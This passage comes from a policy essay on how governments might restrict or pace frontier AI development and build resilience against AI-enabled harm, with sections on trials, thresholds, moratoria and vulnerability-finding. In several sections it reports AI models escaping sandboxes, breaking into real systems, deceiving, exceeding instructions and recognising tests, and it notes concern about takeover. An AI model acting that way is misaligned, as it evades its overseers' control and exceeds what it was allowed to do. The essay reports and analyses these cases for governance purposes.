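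The trial could not rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished in either group. The organisers' account, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the AI group did better at 16 of 17 steps, though the overall advantage was not statistically significant. This hints that the models helped somewhat, but it is weaker evidence than 16 separate successes would be, because the same people performed all the steps. In another experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did biology tasks on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The two results are compatible if the main obstacle for beginners is the physical lab work. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, objects that novices are the wrong people to study, since trained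 biologists are closer to being able to make a weapon and AI might help them more, a possibility the trial did not test.

Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range after they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. In the institute's 2022 tournament, by contrast, months of argument about extinction had changed hardly anyone's mind. Some of the convergence may have come from seeing the other forecasts, but it is encouraging that people could agree more once they had an experiment to discuss. The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double.

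The trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, when the models it tested were already ageing. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months, so it would have nearly doubled in between. By December 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old. A government that had waited for the results would have learned that the previous year's models were probably not much help to a novice, but it would still have had to guess about the current ones.

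This affects the earlier calculation, which assumed that a year of waiting was certain to reveal the truth. Suppose the chance is only 50%, and that a government without an answer takes the precaution at the end of the year anyway. The expected cost of waiting becomes 5.25 + 49.75*q*, and waiting is better only if *q*, the chance of being too late, is below about 9.5%, half the previous figure. So governments that prefer to wait have a strong reason to pay for trials like this one, and to repeat them whenever the models improve.

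## Restricting AI development until safety is shown

A government that decides not to wait for better evidence still has to choose how strict to be. It could make developers publish their test results, or it could stop their work altogether. The table lists the main options from mildest to strictest.

| Measure | Who shows what to whom | What follows a failure | How the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
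| Disclosure and outside testing | Developers show an agency and the public what the tests found | Bad publicity, or a fine for hiding results, but the model can still come out | It lasts as long as the law does |
| Trigger | A developer shows that a model falls short of a danger level fixed in advance | The developer must add stated safeguards or stop | When the safeguards are ready |
| Approval before release | A developer shows a regulator that a model is safe enough | The model stays off the market | When the regulator approves |
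| Timed delay | Nobody has to show anything | There is no test to fail | On a fixed date |
| Moratorium | Developers or scientists show governments that the technology is safe | Everyone's work stays halted | When governments accept the evidence, or on a fixed date |

The order is only rough. A delay of ten years would slow AI more than a moratorium of one.

### Disclosure and outside testing

Reporting rules like those that Casper and colleagues recommend restrict developers very little. Anthropic has proposed a version with deadlines. According to The Decoder, developers of the most capable models would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have six months to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them.

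A developer that picks its own evaluator may pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their mortgage bonds to whichever agency gave the best rating. Anthropic therefore suggests a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies.

Some evaluators already work inside the laboratories. Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Anthropic has given METR and two other organisations "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see much more than those who receive a finished model a week before its release, but Anthropic invited these evaluators voluntarily and no law obliges it to keep them.

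Disclosure protects people only if somebody acts on the information. A published report that a model can help people make nerve gas does not stop anyone from using the model.

### Triggers and voluntary restraint

With a trigger, people decide how to respond to a bad test result before they know the result. This is easier than deciding afterwards, when a company may have spent a billion dollars on the model that failed.

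Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If a model's ability jumps from well below a threshold to well above it between two rounds of testing, the developer finds out only once the dangerous model exists.

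A threshold for biology also depends on judgement, because a test can't easily separate help with a new weapon from help with an old one. Numerical thresholds can require judgement too, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company will treat it as met when AI abilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is the plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from a report by METR that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version of the report. Informed readers can thus disagree about whether a threshold has been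 met, and in this case the company it would restrict decides.

OpenAI has slowed its AI training as well as adding safeguards. In August 2026, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from its sandbox, the isolated system used to test it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

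On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. This made its willingness to exceed instructions especially serious, because a model that works alone for hours has more opportunities to do so.

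The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a valuable product because of a test. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, and it could legally have lowered the standard. The loss was also fairly brief, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody knows what it would have done if the successor had also failed while competitors were selling better models.

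Anthropic has been less willing to bind itself in advance. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The organisers of a November statement from the Center for AI Safety cited this decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Promises to stop while rivals continue are very valuable to the public, but they are also the most expensive for a company to keep.

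Yet at the end of November that year, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would hold back new frontier models until it had improved the software that detects misuse. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's voluntary steps experiments and made no permanent commitment to them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading, as Nolan (2026) also notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This suggests that investors do not always punish a delay, though one morning's share price is weak evidence. A company can decide each time whether to hold back like this, so people can't count on it to do so when it matters most.

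### Approval and the burden of proof

Under an approval system, a regulator decides whether a developer may release a model. The most important feature of such a system is how it treats inconclusive evidence. Almost any regulator would stop a model if tests clearly showed that it would help terrorists, and allow it if they clearly showed that it was harmless. When the results are unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. Normally a government has to show that a product is dangerous before it can ban it, so an unclear result leaves the product on sale. If the burden shifts to the developer, as the Wingspread participants wanted, the same result keeps the product off the market. Since most evidence about advanced AI is inconclusive, the burden of proof would settle most cases.

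No present test can prove that a model is safe. Even in ideal conditions, people would need an enormous number of tests to show that a dangerous failure is rare. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a single failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is 3/*n*, this chance is about 5%. So after *n* clean tests, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. To show that a model fails less than once in 10 million uses, roughly the rate of serious airline accidents per flight, a developer would need around 30 million clean tests. If people used the model a billion times a day, even that rate would mean 100 failures a day.

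The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as Bengio and colleagues report. Testers can also look only for harms they have thought of, and after release users may connect the model to other software or prompt it in ways that no tester tried. Tests can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but passing them does not show that it is safe.

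A law that literally required proof of safety would amount to a ban. Regulators of medicines and aircraft instead require evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. One way to present this evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. A safety case for a nuclear reactor might include the claim that the core will not overheat because there are two cooling systems, supported by test results for each and an explanation of why one accident is unlikely to disable both. For an AI model, the claims might be that the model can't escape from its sandbox and that monitors would catch it if it tried. A regulator can then reject a particular step, for instance because the monitors have never been tested on a model trying to deceive them.

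OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports requiring safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines the safeguards that developers would have to defend in such a document, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release.

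Approval at release may come too late. According to Johnson, models from several companies escaped from internal test environments during the summer of 2026, and some broke into real computer systems while trying to complete a task. If models can cause harm before customers use them, a regulator also has to be able to stop training or internal use.

American officials already held back AI models in 2026 without a licensing law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, so they are an indirect way to decide whether a model is safe. An approval law would at least specify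 what developers have to show.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the wait of 60 to 90 days

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. The request resembles Winter and Bullock's advice to build the means of regulating before anyone needs them. It commits nobody to using those means, which may be why so many people in competing companies could sign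 it.

Amodei asked for more in September and gave details on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a five-part law that combines most of the measures in the table. Parekh explains that it would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, without waiting for its release. Government or licensed private testers could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories, as supervisors do in some banks. A model whose abilities passed a threshold could go no further until its safety and security had caught up.

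The remaining part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and would let an agency lengthen the wait considerably. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security research.

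A fixed wait slows development most when development is fastest. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days to build. A 60-day wait stretches that to 240 days, a third longer. If AI becomes so good at research that a generation takes only 30 days, the same wait stretches it to 90 days, three times as long. A 14-day wait would stretch it to 44 days, about one and a half times as long. These figures assume that work on the next generation stops during the wait. A company could continue that work using its older models, so the real effect would be smaller.

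The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. If nobody could stop AI after six more generations, six such waits would delay that point by 84 days. On the same assumption, the longer waits in Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 12 to 18 months. That would be enough time to finish a study like the trial with 153 novices, but perhaps not to act on the results.

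According to Johnson, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, but was more enthusiastic about stopping training until safeguards are ready, because this rewards developers who make their models safe sooner. A fixed wait offers no such reward, because it lasts 60 days no matter how careful the developer is, unless an agency extends it.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman support limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism is about right if each company judges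 its own safeguards, but too harsh if outsiders judge them and can reject them.

None of this is law yet. The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new statute passed in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first essay and his second. The next Congress meets in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, though the question did not define the term.

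### Calls for a full halt

Others want development to stop. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

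Häggström compares AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes driving more slowly, but Häggström thinks they should stop the car. The comparison assumes there is a cliff ahead and the driver will get no warning before reaching it. Amodei believes careful developers can see enough to steer. He also considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

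In the earlier comparison of testing with a permanent halt, the halt was better above a 20% chance of danger if tests caught half of all dangerous systems, and above about 56% if they caught nine out of ten. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% spans the lower threshold. Christiano's earlier estimate of 46% lies between the two, so it favours a halt if tests catch half of dangerous systems and testing if they catch nine out of ten. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a halt if they trust the tests to different degrees. A temporary halt gives up less than a permanent one, so a smaller danger can justify it, provided that people can use the time to make AI safer.

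### Whether international law already requires regulation

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of extinction by AI. They start from the claim that experts disagree about the size of the risk but generally agree that it is above zero. They then argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty to excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. They also rely on the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

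The claim that the risk of an AI catastrophe is above zero is true but too weak, since the same is presumably true of an alien invasion. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic is a better starting point, and AI probably meets it, since models have deceived people and escaped from sandboxes.

The claim about the precautionary principle is the most doubtful. Lawyers still dispute whether the principle is a general principle of international law, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact scope is still debated. The Rio Declaration applies it to environmental damage and requires only cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues reply that it has expanded to cover any existential risk to humanity. It would be odd to protect people from environmental damage but not from extinction, but international law depends largely on what states have accepted, and their own survey of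 the law weakens their argument. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not specifically address extinction, although its negotiators could have included it.

The right to life gives them a stronger argument. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, because the authorities had known of the danger from an expert report and had done too little about it. Governments have also received many expert warnings about AI. But the methane hazard was well understood, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, and a court might hesitate to choose between them. The argument is also weaker in China, one of the two countries where it matters most, because China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant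 on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty that protects the right to life.

Even if every step holds, a duty to regulate leaves the method open, so a government could claim to fulfil it by making companies report accidents. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing rules did not address the existential threat, but the newer laws in California and New York at least cover catastrophic risks. The argument may be useful against a government that does nothing, but it can't settle the dispute between Amodei and Häggström.

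### Rivals who carry on

The most common objection to slowing down is that competitors won't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem with a standard example from game theory. Suppose two laboratories each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. A laboratory gains 1 more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gains 1 instead of 3. A fine of more than 1 for racing makes slowing down the better choice whatever the rival does. Companies can therefore sincerely ask for a law that would restrict them while refusing to follow its rules alone.

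Häggström rejects this excuse, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Whether one company would delay it by stopping alone depends on which companies remain. If the leader stops, the danger might arrive later, but if the most careful of several equally advanced companies stops, the others would reach the same point at about the same time with fewer precautions. Amodei founded Anthropic partly on the belief that a careful company at the front makes the others more careful, and this belief gives Anthropic a convenient reason to stay at the front. The belief may still be true, but outsiders should want better evidence for it than the company's own account.

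The United States could fine American laboratories but not Chinese ones. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that lead. But if China did not slow down, two or three such waits would use up a six-month lead, and four to six would use up a twelve-month lead. Amodei hopes to preserve the lead with tighter export controls on advanced chips. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation.

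The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the July signatories said no company or country can slow down alone. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements published after the talks.

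On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, according to VandeHei and Allen. By early December, neither the Compact nor the talks with China had produced an agreed limit on the pace of AI development. A hotline doesn't remove the reason to race, but it could still be useful, because two governments that tell each other about accidents may come to see the danger in the same way.

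### Checking that developers comply

One objection to restricting AI development is that nobody will slow down for long if they suspect others are cheating. The July letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", so its signatories accept this objection.

A ban on releasing a model is easy to check because anyone can see whether the model is on sale. A ban on large training runs is harder to enforce but not hopeless, since the runs need large data centres and, as Branwen observed, advanced chips are easy to regulate. However, as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, more training runs will go undetected.

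Amodei's waiting period may be the hardest to check, because the company could keep and use the model but not use it to improve the next one. An inspector would need to know what the company's engineers were asking the model to do. Evaluators with access to the records could find out, which is a good reason to place them inside the laboratories. They would still face borderline cases, such as a safety project that also makes the next model more capable. China and the United States are very unlikely to let each other's inspectors read those records today, so for now the difficulty of checking compliance is a much stronger objection to a treaty than to a national law.

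### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote the argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs that "big labs can absorb" but the many small companies adapting models for particular businesses can't.

Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. A $20 million bill is 0.2% of the annual income of a company that earns $10 billion, but all the income of one that earns $20 million. However, Amodei's plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, where a single model can cost far more than $20 million to train, so a firm that adapts a small model for hospitals would be exempt. The plan's waiting period would also put the leading companies at a disadvantage by delaying the most capable new models while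 competitors caught up.

The more broadly a law exempts small developers, the less it protects against dangers from smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks is right that companies shouldn't write their own rules, and that a threshold could be gradually lowered until it covers start-ups. Those are reasons for legislators to set the threshold carefully and take advice from people outside the industry, but the fact that a rule suits Anthropic doesn't show that the rule is bad.

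Restrictions could also concentrate power. An agency that can block training decides which companies may build the most powerful technology, and a president could use that authority to favour friends. Altman and Brockman, who want limits, also say that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If only two approved companies remained, they might have more influence than most governments. But a race can also concentrate power if one company's AI improves itself so quickly that nobody catches up.

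Officials also have some of this power already, as they showed when Anthropic had to suspend its models. A law that named the test, required published reasons and let companies appeal to a court would limit the government more than the present arrangement. This answer is less convincing for a moratorium. If governments stopped private development but kept working on military AI in secret, the most capable models would belong to armies.

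### How a halt would end

In June 2026 some of the most capable models were off the market, and nobody outside the government could say for how long. A week into this pause, Mowshowitz's *AI #173* put the chance that it would end by 1 July at slightly less than half. Companies can't plan under such uncertainty, and neither can hospitals that depend on the models. A moratorium without a stated end would create the same uncertainty for years.

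The Future of Life Institute's conditions avoid an arbitrary date but may never be met. Scientists could disagree about whether superintelligence is safe for as long as nobody builds it, and a determined minority could always deny that there is a consensus. If no current test can prove safety, a halt until safety is proved will last until someone invents one that can. Supporters might accept that, but they should say so, because they are asking people to give up the benefits of advanced AI for an unknown length of time.

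A government could instead decide each year whether to extend the halt. If a halt costs $10 trillion a year, the earlier threshold means that each additional year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 1 in 800. The first year or two might easily do this, if researchers used the time to learn how to detect deception in existing models. Later years would probably achieve less, partly because researchers would run out of new things to learn from old models. Once another year was no longer expected to lower the risk by 1 in 800, the government should lift the halt, even if nobody had proved that AI was safe.

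That reduction would be as hard to estimate as any other probability in this field. A legislature could approximate the rule by passing a halt that expires after twelve months unless renewed. Supporters would then have to show each year what the halt had achieved, so part of the burden of proof would return to them.

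## Preparing society to withstand harm

A ban on dangerous AI models protects people only while everyone who could build one obeys it. A government can also assume that somebody will eventually misuse a powerful model or lose control of one, and prepare for the damage, as a town on a flood plain builds levees and keeps boats ready. Such preparation builds resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover.

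Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments should disregard estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades, and that people will stay in control of it. They want governments to rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks and to reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who has access to a dangerous capability, for example through export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models or bans on open-weight models.

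### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation. They describe three marks of an extraordinary measure: it is precautionary, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm (such as the company that built a model rather than the criminal who misused it), and it bypasses normal government process, for instance by emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

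The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks in 2026 had all three marks. Amodei's proposed law would also restrict developers because of harm others might do, but Congress would have to pass it like any other law. A duty to report accidents has hardly any of the marks. The test suits misuse better than loss of control, because a developer whose model escapes the company's computers is directly responsible for what happens next.

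### Why nonproliferation is brittle

Governments have kept nuclear weapons to a few countries through a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This was possible because a bomb requires enriched uranium, a requirement that is very hard to get around. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no such bottleneck, since the methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. Advanced chips come closest, but companies may already be evading the controls on them. In July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). People without the chips can also download an open-weight model or pay to use someone else's model over the internet.

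The time gained by a restriction depends on how quickly freely available models catch up. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days earlier the public could first use a closed model that was at least as good. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about 4.4 months. The lag in hacking skills is longer, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Restricting closed models alone would therefore gain roughly two to seven months.

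Governments would have to restrict open-weight models too in order to gain more time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demands for restriction to escalate, perhaps to official approval for every release or limits on where AI researchers may move. They ask supporters of restriction to state in advance where they would stop.

They take a warning from encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can read them. In the 1990s American officials feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. The government imposed export controls, proposed a back door that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

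The precedent of restrictions on encryption is a good reason to doubt officials' judgement of what a new technology is worth. It is weaker evidence about whether restrictions on AI could work, because an encryption algorithm is short enough to print on a T-shirt, while training a leading AI model requires a data centre. Encryption is also mainly defensive, whereas a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

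Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that people would come to depend on a single safeguard. If only a few companies could build powerful models, most businesses would use the same ones, and a flaw in one model could affect every business using it. Worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows and shared its flaws. Restriction would also leave fewer outsiders able to study the models' safety. If thieves stole a model's weights, or someone found a much cheaper way to train one, a country that had relied on restriction would have no other defences ready.

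### Stopping harm at a later step

A thief who wants to break into a company by email has to find an employee's details, write a convincing message, get it past the spam filter and trick the employee into giving up a password. AI can write the message, but the model can't tell whether the person requesting a polite email about an invoice is an accountant or a thief. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think model refusals will never be the main protection against misuse. They would stop the thief at later steps, with better filters, browsers that block fake websites and training for employees. The same approach works for larger harms.

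| Harm | Who acts | Where they stop it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Software developers, and the hospitals, schools and firms that use their programs | At the flaw, before an attacker uses it | Skilled people's time to check, write and install repairs |
| Biological attack | Suppliers of DNA and laboratory equipment | When someone orders the materials | Checks on every order, and delays for honest researchers |
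| Infrastructure failure | Power companies, hospitals and stock exchanges | When a fault begins to spread | Spare equipment, and staff who can work without AI |

Software defenders already use powerful automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can help defenders in the same way if somebody pays for it. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies often can't defend themselves, so the 2026 essay proposes AI-assisted testing for them and rewards for experts who report flaws in these institutions' systems.

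In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to search for flaws in important software. *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that Anthropic pledged $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations. This total is about a thousandth of the $100 billion safety programme in the earlier examples, but it doesn't include the time people spend repairing the flaws.

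A would-be bioterrorist with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The trial with 153 novices suggested that laboratory work remained a serious obstacle in mid-2025. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer's sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen, and governments can track dangerous materials. Narayanan and Kapoor also want trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps before a terrorist does. These measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. However, an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Screening also restricts access, but to the DNA instead of the model, which makes sense because a parcel is easier to inspect than a download.

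Infrastructure can fail without any attacker. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for RAND, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. Jackson relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody can foresee. Operators can't prevent every fault, but they can limit the damage. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets introduced new circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far. A power company can similarly limit an AI system's access to what its task requires, make the equipment return to a safe state if the system fails, and keep staff who can run the grid by hand. Such backup capacity is idle most of the time, so a company under pressure to cut costs may get rid of it.

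Operators also need to hear about accidents elsewhere. If an AI system recommends a fatal dose in one hospital, every other hospital that uses it should know within days. Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory incident reporting, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Incident Database already collects cases, but it relies on news reports, so it misses accidents that journalists never hear about.

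Jackson models emergency planning on civil defence and the American preparations for terrorism after September 2001, in which households, firms, cities and the national government all had roles. A city might plan how to send out ambulances if its dispatch software failed for a week. Jackson also makes an argument aimed at governments that care more about winning the AI race than about safety. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while a rival starts a year later with the same gains but loses only 20. The rival catches up four years after the first country started and stays ahead after that.

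### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Project Glasswing is a fair test of resilience in practice because it has given defenders a head start with a powerful model. By early November 2026 it had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, which Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* for Infosecurity Magazine. In its public ledger, Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after a program. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 in two months.

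The figure of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's own dashboard and found that maintainers had published repairs for 629 flaws, only 217 of which the ledger listed as "fixed". Neither count includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft make privately to their own products. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws. But even at 629 repairs in seven months, maintainers would need about four years to deal with the remaining 4,450 or so. Many of the reports are recent, so the pace may pick up, but it would have to increase a great deal to keep ahead of open-weight models that lag by a few months.

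The main obstacle is that people have to check what the AI finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which moves the checking to people with even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

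AI can also write repairs, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws in real software. The models seldom blocked every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Developers have since replaced both models with newer ones, which may do better.

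Maintainers are getting less time to repair flaws in their software. Someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it secret at first so that the maintainer can repair it. From January 2027, Anthropic will cut this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as the programs that run critical infrastructure. This is sensible, but it leaves some of the most important systems exposed for longest. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a separate programme with 11 firms to bring Claude to the defenders of industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as power stations.

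The backlog has not yet led to a wave of attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may be of little use to attackers, or attackers may not have found them yet. Either way, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that resilience takes investment. There are now too few people to check and repair the flaws, so paying maintainers would probably help more than another scanner.

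### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

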